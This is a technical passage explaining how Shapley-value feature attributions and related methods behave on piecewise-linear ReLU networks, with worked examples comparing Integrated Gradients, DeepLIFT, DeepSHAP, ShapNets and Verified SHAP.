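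In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) credit this decomposition to earlier work by Sudjianto and colleagues and extend it to convolutional and graph networks. The decomposition fails for networks that multiply the outputs of two layers, because the pieces are then no longer linear. Transformers do this in their attention layers, so the results in this section don't apply exactly to them.

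The neuron in the running example has two regions. Where 2·x1 + x2 is greater than 1, W_x is (2, 1) and b_x is −1, and elsewhere both are zero. A deeper example feeds two neurons from the opening section, a = max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1) and c = max(0, x2 − x1), into a third neuron that outputs max(0, a − c). Three neurons have eight possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, but only five occur in this network.

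| a | c | Output neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | on | 2·x1 + x2 − 1 |
| on | on | on | 3·x1 − 1 |
| on | on | off | 0 |
| off | on | off | 0 |
| off | off | off | 0 |

When all three neurons are on, the two routes from x2 to the output cancel out, and small changes in x2 have no effect.

The last three rows give the same function, so one could also count them as a single region. That region is not convex, because it contains (1/3, 1) and (1, −1), where the output is 0, but not their midpoint (2/3, 0), where the output is 1/3. For this reason, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish "activation regions", which have a fixed pattern and are always convex, from "linear regions", which can combine several activation regions. They show that the numbers of activation and linear regions are typically very similar, and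 many authors use the terms interchangeably.

### How many regions trained networks have

Deep networks can have an enormous number of linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) describes a known construction that computes a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth using only 3n + 4 neurons. However, adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of the teeth, and trained networks have far fewer regions than such constructions allow.

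A ReLU network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has 192 hidden neurons. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that a straight line segment through the input space of such a network crosses at most (64 + 1)³, or about 275,000, linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST digits and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training example. The count stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training, which would be about 200 here. On a two-dimensional slice, they found roughly half the square of the number of neurons, which would be about 18,000 here. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) report counts of similar size on a slice for trained classifiers, with 12,817 regions for MNIST and 78,178 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

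These numbers are small only compared with the theoretical maximum. In the full 784-dimensional space of the digits, even a modest network has too many regions to list. But the count can exaggerate how much a network's function bends. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that many regions of trained networks have similar linear functions. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that trained networks can use far fewer activation patterns than theory predicts for random weights.

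For Shapley values, the size of the regions matters more than their number. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary, multiplied by the number of neurons, was between 0.4 and 1.5. With 192 neurons, the average distance is therefore between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, replacing one white pixel with black moves the input a distance of 1, over a hundred times as far. The nearest boundary may lie in another direction, but a step that long will usually cross at least one boundary.

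### A point, a line and the edges of a box

The network is linear in each region, so its gradient there is constant and equal to W_x. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Three common attribution methods multiply a feature's difference from the baseline, x_i − x′_i, by an average of the partial derivative for that feature. The methods differ in the points they average over.

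| Method | Where it averages the derivative | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient times difference | at the input (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| baseline Shapley | along the edges of the box between (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

For the neuron in the running example, the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 1). Both features are 1 away from the baseline, so the gradient method gives them scores of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The sum is 3 because the method extends the linear function at the input, 2·x1 + x2 − 1, all the way to the baseline. That function equals 2 at the input and −1 at (0, 0). The neuron's actual output at (0, 0) is 0, because the ReLU turns off between the input and the baseline, so the correct total is 2. In general, the sum of the gradient scores differs from the correct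 total by the gap between the network's output at the baseline and the value of the extended linear function there.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the derivative along the way:

$$\phi_i^{IG} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

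In the running example, the point a fraction α of the way along the line is (α, α), where the neuron's total is 3α − 1. The neuron is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest, so the average derivatives are 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. The scores sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input because the small changes along any path from one to the other add up to the whole change.

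For a ReLU network, the integral is a finite sum. Each region on the line contributes its weights multiplied by the share of the line inside it. Qi and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds exactly where the line crosses between regions, one layer at a time. Most users instead average the gradient at evenly spaced points, which is less precise. For the neuron in the running example, using the midpoints of ten equal steps gives scores of 1.4 and 0.7. These sum to 2.1, so some of the error is visible in the total, unlike in permutation sampling.

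Baseline Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the corners of the box between the baseline and the input, since each corner is the hybrid input for one coalition. Adding feature i to a coalition moves the input along an edge of the box, and the output changes by the average derivative along that edge times x_i − x′_i. For the neuron in the running example, the box has two edges in the x1 direction. On the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the neuron is on for only half the way, so the average derivative is 1. On the edge from (0, 1) to (1, 1), it is on the whole way, and the average is 2. The mean of the two is x1's score, 1.5. In the x2 direction, the neuron is off along one edge and on along the other, so x2's score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

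The two methods also divide the neuron's constant of −1 differently. Integrated Gradients reduces the nominal scores, 2 and 1, by a third each, while the other method subtracts half a unit from each.

Either method can miss something that the other detects. The neuron max(0, x2 − x1 − 0.5) is off along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives both features zero. But the neuron outputs 0.5 at the corner (0, 1), so the Shapley values are −0.25 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. A change to the network that affects its output only inside the box can alter Integrated Gradients but not Shapley values.

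For images, points on the line are probably safer to use than corners of the box. A point on the line from a black baseline to a photograph is a darker copy of the photograph, while a corner is the photograph with parts blacked out. For a table with coded categories, the corners are probably safer because they contain only values that can occur, while a point halfway between the codes for "married" and "single" means nothing. Using the line also requires far less computation. One gradient calculation gives the derivatives for all features, so a hundred points take a hundred gradient calculations however many features there are, while the box has 2^n corners for n features.

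### How much the line and the corners differ in practice

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, show that the two methods agree exactly on any model that is a sum of smooth functions of single features. The methods also agree on products of different features, but not on x1·x2². At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, because changing either feature alone leaves the product at 0. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3, because x2 enters the product twice.

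Functions such as max(x1, x2) arise naturally in ReLU networks. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the larger input. Its scores are 1 and 0 at (1, 0.9) but 0 and 1 at (0.9, 1), although the input has barely changed and the output is still 1. The Shapley values move only from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. Someone using Integrated Gradients to explain two nearly identical loan applications would find such a reversal hard to defend.

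Feng and colleagues then ran simulations to see how much the methods differ on fitted networks. They trained ReLU networks on 10,000 noisy data points generated from a known formula and explained 100 random inputs relative to the midpoint of the data. The first formula was a sum of five functions of single features, such as x2³ and the square root of |x5|. The two methods agree exactly on that formula, so any disagreement had to come from the network's approximation of it. The second formula had eight features and several kinds of interaction, including 2·max(x5, x6) and 1.5·|x7 + x8|.

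On the first formula, they judged that the differences were not substantial. On the second, the methods disagreed even when applied to the true formula, and using the fitted networks instead did not increase the disagreement much. They concluded that the choice of method is mostly a matter of convenience, and they preferred baseline Shapley because it also works for tree models, whose outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

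This conclusion probably doesn't extend to images or to tables with strongly correlated columns. In the simulations, all features were independent and spread evenly over the same range, so the networks had plenty of training data near both the line and the corners of every box. When features are correlated, many corners have no training data near them, and the two methods can differ by much more.

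### When one set of weights is enough

In one simple case, the regions do make Shapley values easy. Suppose that all the corners of the box lie in a single region, where the network equals w·x + b. Adding feature i to any coalition S changes one input from x′_i to x_i and leaves the others as they are, so

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on S. Every marginal contribution of feature i is the same number, so their average is also that number:

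$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

For the neuron in the running example with baseline (1, 0), x1 doesn't change, so the only corners are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the neuron is on at both. The formula gives 2·(1 − 1) = 0 for x1 and 1·(1 − 0) = 1 for x2, the same scores as the full calculation. The region is convex, so it contains the whole box if it contains the corners. The gradient method and Integrated Gradients therefore also give 0 and 1.

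The formula can be nearly right even when the corners lie in different regions. If the derivative for feature i varies by no more than ε over the edges in that feature's direction, the error is at most ε times |x_i − x′_i|. A network with thousands of regions can therefore have scores close to those given by the one-region formula if the regions' weights are almost the same.

Even when the input and the baseline are in the same region, a hybrid of the two can be in another. For example, the neuron max(0, x1 + x2) is on and outputs 1 at both the input (2, −1) and the baseline (−1, 2). It outputs 4 at the hybrid (2, 2) and is off at the hybrid (−1, −1).

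| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| one-region formula | 3 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | −3 |
| baseline Shapley | 2 | −2 |

When the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region, Integrated Gradients matches the formula because the region is convex and therefore contains the line between them. Other corners of the box they span can still lie outside the region.

### Claims of exact scores from region decompositions

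According to two papers from 2023, splitting a ReLU network into its linear regions gives fast and exact SHAP values. Villani and McBurney state the formula for a single region and correctly require the masked inputs for all coalitions to lie in that region. In an appendix, they acknowledge that masking a feature will probably move the input to another region most of the time. For that case they prove a general formula, which uses the weights and constant of each masked input's own region in the Shapley sum.

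The general formula is correct but doesn't reduce the work. The sum still has a term for every coalition. To find out which linear function applies to a hybrid, one has to work out its activation pattern, and by the time one has run the network to do so, the output is already known. (The Shapley weight in the main text of the paper is also misprinted. With two features it comes to 1.5 and 1 instead of 1/2 and 1/2, though the appendix has the standard weight.)

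Villani and Schoots (2023) prove in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* that any deep ReLU network can be rewritten as a network with three hidden layers, some of whose weights are infinite. The new network contains the linear function of every region and selects the right one for each input. It computes the same function as the original and so has the same Shapley values, but the rewriting by itself does not make them easier to calculate.

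They then claim that if the input x and the whole background distribution lie in one region with weights w, the exact SHAP value of feature i is w_i times the difference between x_i and the background average of that feature. Their proof relies on the network being linear in that region. But the hybrids mix values from x and a background point, and a hybrid can leave a region that contains both, as the example of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) shows. When x is (2, −1) and the only background point is (−1, 2), their formula gives 3 and −3, while the true scores are 2 and −2. The claim holds if the region also contains every hybrid.

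Even when corrected, the result applies to few of the explanations people want. A bank, for example, usually wants to compare a rejected applicant with accepted or average ones. If the linear regions are small, the only background points that meet the result's conditions are nearly identical to the applicant, so the scores divide up a tiny difference in output.

Finding all the regions also takes a lot of computation. The algorithm of Villani and Schoots may have to search 2^N patterns for a network of N neurons. In their tests, a network with six neurons in its first hidden layer and five in its second took almost 100 seconds. They also divided a trained 16-neuron network, which classified irises by two measurements, into its regions and found that all the test flowers fell into only five of them. This suggests saving computation by finding only the regions that contain data, but the hybrids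 needed for Shapley values often fall outside those regions.

Linear pieces still help some exact methods. For example, the method by Boetius and colleagues can finish early when large groups of hybrids lie on a single piece.

### Curved scores from a piecewise-linear network

One might expect the scores of a piecewise-linear network to be piecewise linear too, so that each region would have its own simple rule for turning inputs into scores. Under the marginal rule this is generally false. Take the neuron max(0, x1 + x2) again, and let both inputs be independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. If x1 is known and x2 is not, the neuron is on only for values of x2 above −x1, and the expected output is

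$$v(\{1\}) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-x_1}^{1}(x_1 + t)\,dt = \frac{(1 + x_1)^2}{4}$$

This is a parabola, although the neuron itself has only straight pieces. As x1 increases, the output rises for each value of x2 that already turns the neuron on, and more values of x2 turn it on. By symmetry, v({2}) is (1 + x2)²/4. The average output, v(∅), is 1/3, and the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)}{2} - \frac{1}{6} + \frac{(1 + x_1)^2 - (1 + x_2)^2}{8}$$

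The formula for the score of x2 is the same, with x1 and x2 exchanged. The squared terms remain even where the neuron is off, so the scores vary among inputs where the output and gradient are both zero.

| Input | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −0.167 | −0.167 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −0.042 | −0.292 |
| (0.8, −1) | 0 | 0.238 | −0.572 |

In every row, the scores sum to −1/3, the difference between the output and the average output. In the last row, x1 has a positive score because a value of 0.8 would turn the neuron on for most values of x2. The score thus depends on the neuron's output at other inputs, some far from the one being explained.

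The curve comes from averaging over a continuous background. Each background value of x2 puts a kink in the expected output at a different value of x1, and infinitely many kinks merge into a smooth curve. A calculation with 100 background rows gives up to 100 kinks in v({1}), so the scores are then piecewise linear, but with far more pieces than the neuron has. A single baseline also adds kinks. For the running neuron with baseline (0, 0),

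$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\max(0,\, 2x_1 - 1) + \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \max(0,\, x_2 - 1)\bigr]$$

The middle term is the neuron itself. The other two terms change slope along the lines x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1, which differ from the neuron's own boundary. Integrated Gradients scores are curved functions of the input, even with a single baseline. Where the example neuron is on, the Integrated Gradients score for x1 is 2·x1·(1 − 1/(2·x1 + x2)).

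Tree models behave differently. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether x1 is above 0, and so divides the input space into rectangles with a constant output in each. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that the marginal Shapley values are also constant within each rectangle of the grid formed by extending every dividing line across the whole input space. For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 if both features are positive and 0 otherwise, with inputs spread evenly as before. Both features then score 3/8 at every point where both are positive, including (0.1, 0.9) and (1, 1).

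The difference comes from the direction of the boundaries. With a tree, moving x1 within its grid cell never changes which values of x2 lead to which output. The boundary of max(0, x1 + x2) runs diagonally, so any small change in x1 changes the set of x2 values that turn the neuron on. Filom and colleagues make the same point with max(0, x1 − x2), which is zero on half of the unit square, but its marginal scores vary there.

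This greatly affects how much computation the scores require. For CatBoost, a type of tree model whose trees apply the same test at every branch of a level, Filom and colleagues calculate the scores for each leaf once, store them in a table and look them up for each new input. Such a table cannot hold the scores of a typical ReLU network, because they change continuously within a region. Filom and colleagues note that a piecewise-linear model would have piecewise-linear scores if its regions were rectangular. But a first-layer neuron's boundary is parallel to the sides of such regions only if the neuron depends on a single feature, and in an ordinary fully connected network every first-layer neuron depends on all of them.

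## Using the network's structure: layer rules, special architectures and exact bounds

Anyone who has a network's weights can trace a prediction back through the layers, dividing each neuron's output among its inputs until the whole prediction is divided among the features. This takes little more computation than a gradient, but it only approximates the Shapley values. To get exact values, a developer can build a network that calculates its own scores. For a small existing network, a program can instead calculate guaranteed bounds for huge groups of coalitions at once.

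### DeepLIFT

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a layer method called DeepLIFT. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, calculating multipliers. A multiplier is one neuron's contribution to the change in another, divided by the first neuron's own change. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) contrasts this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit rather than multipliers from layer to layer.

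A multiplier resembles a partial derivative, but it covers the whole step from the baseline to the input instead of a tiny one. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If feature x_i affects the output z through hidden neurons y_j, then

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\; m_{y_j \to z}$$

and the feature's score is this multiplier times the feature's difference from its baseline value.

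For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For an activation function, the "Rescale" rule divides the change in its output by the change in its input. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the example neuron's total rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The weighted changes of 2 and 1 become scores of 4/3 and 2/3. These correctly add up to 2, but the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. For a single neuron, Rescale always gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, because both methods multiply every weight by the neuron's average slope between the baseline and the input.

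Rescale still improves on the plain gradient when an output has reached a ceiling. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) equals 1 at (1, 1), where its gradient is zero. With baseline (0, 0), Rescale gives each feature 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

The rule does worse when inputs push a neuron in opposite directions. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates the smaller of two positive numbers as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2). At (2, 1), the neuron's total input and its output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the neuron. After the final subtraction, x1 scores 2 − 2 = 0 and x2 scores 1. But the Shapley values are both 0.5, because neither number alone can raise the minimum above zero.

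A second rule, "RevealCancel", corrects this. It adds up all the changes that raise the neuron's total, t, and all those that lower it, then treats the two sums as players in a small game of their own. If the total starts at t₀ and the two sums are Δt⁺ and Δt⁻, the positive part gets

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(t_0 + \Delta t^+) - f(t_0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(t_0 + \Delta t^+ + \Delta t^-) - f(t_0 + \Delta t^-)\bigr]$$

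where f is the activation function. In the example, adding the positive part first raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so it gets 1.5. The negative part gets −0.5. Subtracting these from x1's direct contribution of 2 and x2's of 0 gives both features the correct 0.5.

RevealCancel doesn't help with the neuron in the running example at (1, 1), because both inputs push its total upwards, so there is no negative part. The scores are again 4/3 and 2/3. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) describe Rescale and RevealCancel as versions of one approximation. The approximation divides a neuron's inputs into groups, finds the exact Shapley value of each group, and shares that value within the group in proportion to the weighted changes. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two.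 More groups can reduce the error, but the computation grows exponentially with their number.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. A convolutional network had to detect, among other things, whether a sequence contained both of the short patterns GATA1 and TAL1. When both were present, Rescale, Integrated Gradients and the gradient method sometimes missed the contribution of TAL1. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but in the convolutional layers Rescale gave less noisy scores. A neuron that never switches on may be responding only to noise, and RevealCancel can still give credit to its inputs. Shapley values do this too, as the neuron max(0, x2 − x1) showed in the opening section. The scores that looked best on DNA therefore came partly from Rescale, which is usually further from the Shapley values than RevealCancel.

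### DeepSHAP and models in series

Lundberg and Lee introduced DeepSHAP in 2017 as an adaptation of DeepLIFT. According to Chen and colleagues, it originally applied the Rescale rule with a single baseline, the average of the background data. Their later version uses each background row as a separate baseline and averages the resulting scores. The two versions agree for a linear model but not for a ReLU network. The table shows the scores for the neuron in the running example at (1, 1) when the background contains (0, 0) and (1, 0) equally often.

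| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale from the average input, (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescale from each background row, then averaged | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| exact marginal Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Averaging the scores corrects their sum, because the neuron's average output over the background is 0.5, not 0. The Rescale rule's errors remain, and x2 now ranks above x1 although their exact scores are equal.

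Chen and colleagues also compared a black baseline with 1,000 random training images on a network that classifies small colour photographs. The black baseline gave dark pixels little credit, even where they looked important, while averaging over the training images gave them much more. In another experiment, they explained the predicted mortality of a 74-year-old man. His age and sex had large scores when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared only with older men, his sex no longer mattered and his level of physical activity mattered much more.

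Chaining scores across layers could give the wrong result even if every layer's scores were exact Shapley values. Suppose the running example's neuron, h, feeds a second neuron that outputs max(0, h − 1). At (1, 1), h is 2 and the final output is 1. With baseline (0, 0), the exact scores for h are 1.5 and 0.5. The final output changes by half as much as h, so the chained scores are 0.75 and 0.25. But the true scores are 0.5 and 0.5, because neither feature alone raises the final output above zero. The scores differ because chaining halves every change in h, whereas the second neuron blocks the first unit of h and passes on the second in full.

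A single neuron, max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 2), computes the same function. Its exact scores, calculated without chaining, would be 0.5 and 0.5. So the chained scores can depend on how a network calculates its output as well as on the output itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee equal scores for networks that compute the same function.

Their main extension is to a series of models, which need not all be neural networks. For example, a bank's model might use a credit score and a fraud score that come from other companies' models. The bank first divides its prediction among its own inputs, including the two scores. It then sends each score's share to the company that produced the score, and that company divides the share among its own features in proportion to their contributions to the score. Nobody has to reveal a model, but all three companies must use the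 same baselines.

Chen and colleagues simulated this arrangement with tree models and a small neural network. Replacing the five features that had the largest positive or negative scores changed the predictions about as much as replacing five chosen by KernelSHAP or a sampling method. The chained calculation was several orders of magnitude faster. It is exact if every model in the series is linear, but biased in general. Chen and colleagues recommend it for debugging and for finding results that deserve closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest that a slower method with stronger guarantees, run to completion, or an interpretable model may be more appropriate.

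In an earlier paper, *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, Li and Cui (2019) derived a formula that approximates the Shapley values of a ReLU neuron with a zero baseline. Each input's score is the sum of its weighted value and an equal share of the neuron's constant, multiplied by the approximate probability that a random coalition turns the neuron on. For the neuron in the running example, the probability is 0.65 and the scores are 0.98 and 0.33, which are both too low. To pass credit between layers, Li and Cui rescale the scores to the correct sum, which gives exactly 1.5 and 0.5.

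That success depends on the example. For max(0, x1 + x2) at (2, −1), the rescaled rule gives 2 and −1, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. Li and Cui themselves call the rule a crude approximation for deep networks, because it treats neurons as if they switched on independently.

### Networks that calculate their own scores

Before training a network, a developer can choose a design that makes its Shapley values easy to compute. The simplest is an additive model, which passes each feature through its own small network and sums the outputs. Each feature's score is then the change in its own term, but the features can't interact. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) describes a design that allows limited interaction.

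ShapNets are networks built from units that each receive only a few features, usually two to four. Each unit contains a small network, runs it on every coalition of the unit's features, and outputs their Shapley values instead of a single number. With two features, this takes four runs. If the neuron in our running example were such a unit, it would output 1.5 and 0.5, and a later step would add them to get 2.

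A shallow ShapNet adds the outputs of many units. By additivity, a feature's score in the whole network is the sum of its scores in the units that receive it, so the totals are exact. With 20 features and a unit for every pair, the network has 190 units, and computing the scores takes 760 runs of very small networks. Computing exact scores for an ordinary network with 20 features would take more than a million runs of the full network.

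However, a shallow ShapNet can't represent an interaction among more features than a single unit receives. If each unit receives two features, no choice of weights lets the network calculate x1·x2·x3. Tests of OddSHAP suggested that image and text networks rely on interactions among five or more features, so this restriction probably reduces accuracy on such data.

Deep ShapNets get round this restriction by using the scores from one layer as inputs to the next, so that a later unit can combine information from many features. Because this is chaining again, the final scores are no longer guaranteed to be Shapley values. Wang and colleagues prove only that the scores have the correct sum and that a feature equal to its baseline scores zero. They report that ShapNets perform comparably to other deep models. Because the scores are part of the network, a developer can also train it to keep them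 sparse or smooth, which isn't possible with ordinary methods that explain a finished network.

*HarsanyiNet* (2023) introduces a network that computes the interactions from the opening section, which are often named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Each hidden neuron represents the interaction of one group of features and outputs zero unless all of them are present. A single run of the network therefore gives both the prediction and the interactions. Dividing each interaction equally among the features in its group gives the Shapley values, with reported rounding errors of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷.

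Unlike a shallow ShapNet, HarsanyiNet doesn't limit the size of the feature groups it can represent. But 20 features have over a million possible groups, and a HarsanyiNet with 1,000 hidden neurons can represent at most 1,000 of them. Whether that is enough depends on how many interactions the task involves.

Neither design can explain a network that is already in use. A bank with an ordinary ReLU network would have to train a ShapNet or a HarsanyiNet and use it to make decisions about applicants. If the bank only trained the new network to imitate the old one, the scores would be exact for the new network but could still be wrong for the old one.

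### Verified SHAP: bounds that close in on the exact scores

Boetius and colleagues published Verified SHAP in 2026. It calculates exact scores for an ordinary trained network, often without running it on every coalition. It borrows its tools from neural network verification, a field that tries to prove statements about a network's output for whole ranges of inputs. To find the score of feature i, the method works as follows:

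1. Put all the coalitions that lack feature i into one group, called a branch.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on feature i's marginal contribution to any coalition in the branch.
3. Multiply the bounds by the total Shapley weight of the coalitions in the branch, and add up the results for all branches. This gives bounds on the score.
4. Choose a branch and another feature j, and split the branch into the coalitions with j and those without. Then return to step 2, and stop when the bounds on the score are close enough.

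The bounds in step 2 come from bound propagation. The program lets each undecided feature take any value between its baseline and its actual value, instead of switching it on or off. It then uses the range of possible values in each layer to calculate the range in the next.

For feature 1 of the running neuron with baseline (0, 0), the first branch contains the empty coalition and {2}, so x2 can range from 0 to 1. With x1 = 1, the neuron's total is between 1 and 2, and so is its output. With x1 = 0, the total is between −1 and 0, so the output is 0. The marginal contribution of x1 is therefore between 1 and 2, and so is the score, because this branch has all the weight.

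Splitting the branch on feature 2 leaves one coalition in each half. The contribution is exactly 1 without x2 and exactly 2 with it. Each half has weight 1/2, so both bounds on the score become 1.5.

Bounds can start out much looser than this. For feature 2, x1 is undecided. The output is between 0 and 2 with x2 present and between 0 and 1 with x2 absent, so simple interval arithmetic puts the contribution between −1 and 2. The real contributions are 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic does not account for x1 having the same value in both outputs. Boetius and colleagues therefore use a tighter method that bounds the output with linear functions.

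The weight of a branch has a simple formula. If the splits so far have fixed s features, with r of them present, the branch's total weight is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

A branch's weight doesn't depend on how many features remain undecided. With 64 features, a branch that fixes one feature as present and another as absent has weight 1/6 and contains 2^61 coalitions. If the upper and lower bounds on the contribution are equal in that branch, the program doesn't have to examine those coalitions individually.

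The method finishes at the first step for a linear model. For a ReLU network, it can finish once the network is linear across each branch. In the worst case, it splits until every branch holds a single coalition. To avoid this, it first splits the branches that add most to the uncertainty, and it bounds v(S) instead of the contributions so that all the features can share the same branches.

### How far the exact method reaches

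The largest exact result is for a small convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a "2" into an 8 × 8 grid and explained the network's score for the class "4", using a black baseline. The game has 2^64 coalitions, more than 10^19. After 25 seconds, the bounds showed which squares raised or lowered the score. After 34 seconds, their program had found the exact Shapley values without splitting any branch down to a single coalition.

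The computation was so fast because the network's output was constant across many coalitions. The black baseline probably explains part of this, because many squares of a digit image are already black. The result is exact for that baseline but doesn't show whether black was a sensible choice. Verified SHAP covers the baseline and marginal rules but not the conditional one.

On tabular data, Boetius and colleagues used the marginal rule with 100 background rows and a ten-minute limit. They compared the method with an optimised program that lists every coalition. The table gives median times in seconds over ten inputs. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the program ran out of time or memory.

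| Data | Features | Listing all coalitions | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| mushrooms | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| cars | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| steel plates | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| annealed metal | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
| sonar echoes | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

Listing every coalition was faster than Verified SHAP up to 20 features, but then ran out of GPU memory. A program that listed them in smaller batches might handle more features, so the point at which Verified SHAP becomes the better choice depends on the software. Adding only five features also increases the number of coalitions from 2^20 to 2^25.

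The 60-feature result is of limited use because its margin is 10% in either direction. If the features shared the output equally, each would have less than 2% of it, and the margin would be too wide to show which of them mattered. In a separate test on one sonar input, the method narrowed the margin to 1.13% in 400 seconds, which is enough to identify the largest scores but perhaps not to rank the rest.

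The number of features doesn't determine how long the method takes. The method found tight bounds for sonar echoes in 13 seconds but failed to find them on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. One of these failures, on lung cancer data, involved a network with only eight hidden neurons. Users can recognise a difficult case early, because the width of the first bounds predicted the number of branches, with a correlation of 0.956 on logarithmic scales.

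The number of neurons does not determine the running time either. On the mushroom data, the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, up to networks with 32,768 hidden neurons. But these networks all had one hidden layer, and most classified the mushrooms perfectly, so they had probably learned much the same function. The activation function made a larger difference. A mushroom network with eight ReLU neurons took 25 seconds, and one with eight tanh neurons took 670. Tanh is a smooth curve with no linear pieces, so the bounds rarely become exactly equal before a branch is very small. Allowing a margin of 0.1% cut the tanh network's time to 61 seconds.

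All these networks are tiny compared with a modern language model, and Boetius and colleagues call their work a first step. They expect the method to handle larger networks as verification tools improve.

### Testing the estimators against exact scores

Verified SHAP may be most useful for checking faster methods. Boetius and colleagues used its exact scores to test estimators on networks with up to 25 features, using the data average as the baseline. LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, confirming earlier results on smaller games. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely across datasets, which earlier tests on random forests had not shown.

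Boetius and colleagues also gave KernelSHAP and TreeMSR as many samples as the graphics processor's memory allowed on the mushroom, credit-card default and car data, but neither matched the accuracy of Verified SHAP. A single run doesn't show how far off its estimate might be, so they ran each estimator 100 times. On the mushroom data, the 100 KernelSHAP runs took 346 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the exact scores. But one run took only about 3.5 seconds, and ten would give a rough idea of the spread. Sampling is still the practical choice for most explanations, and exact bounds are worth the extra time when a small error could change a decision.

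## How local a local Shapley value is

An exact Shapley value for one prediction can still depend on how the network behaves far from the input being explained. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, demonstrate this with a function that switches between two sums:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

The six inputs are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and the function never uses x5. At the input (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0, −0.5), x6 is negative, so the output is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and changing x3 or x4 would not affect it. The average output over the data is 0, so the scores must add up to 0.3.

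| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Score | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.35 |

The unused x3 scores higher than x1, which contributes two thirds of the output. The features are independent and the scores are exact, so neither correlation nor sampling error can explain this.

### How an unused feature gets a score

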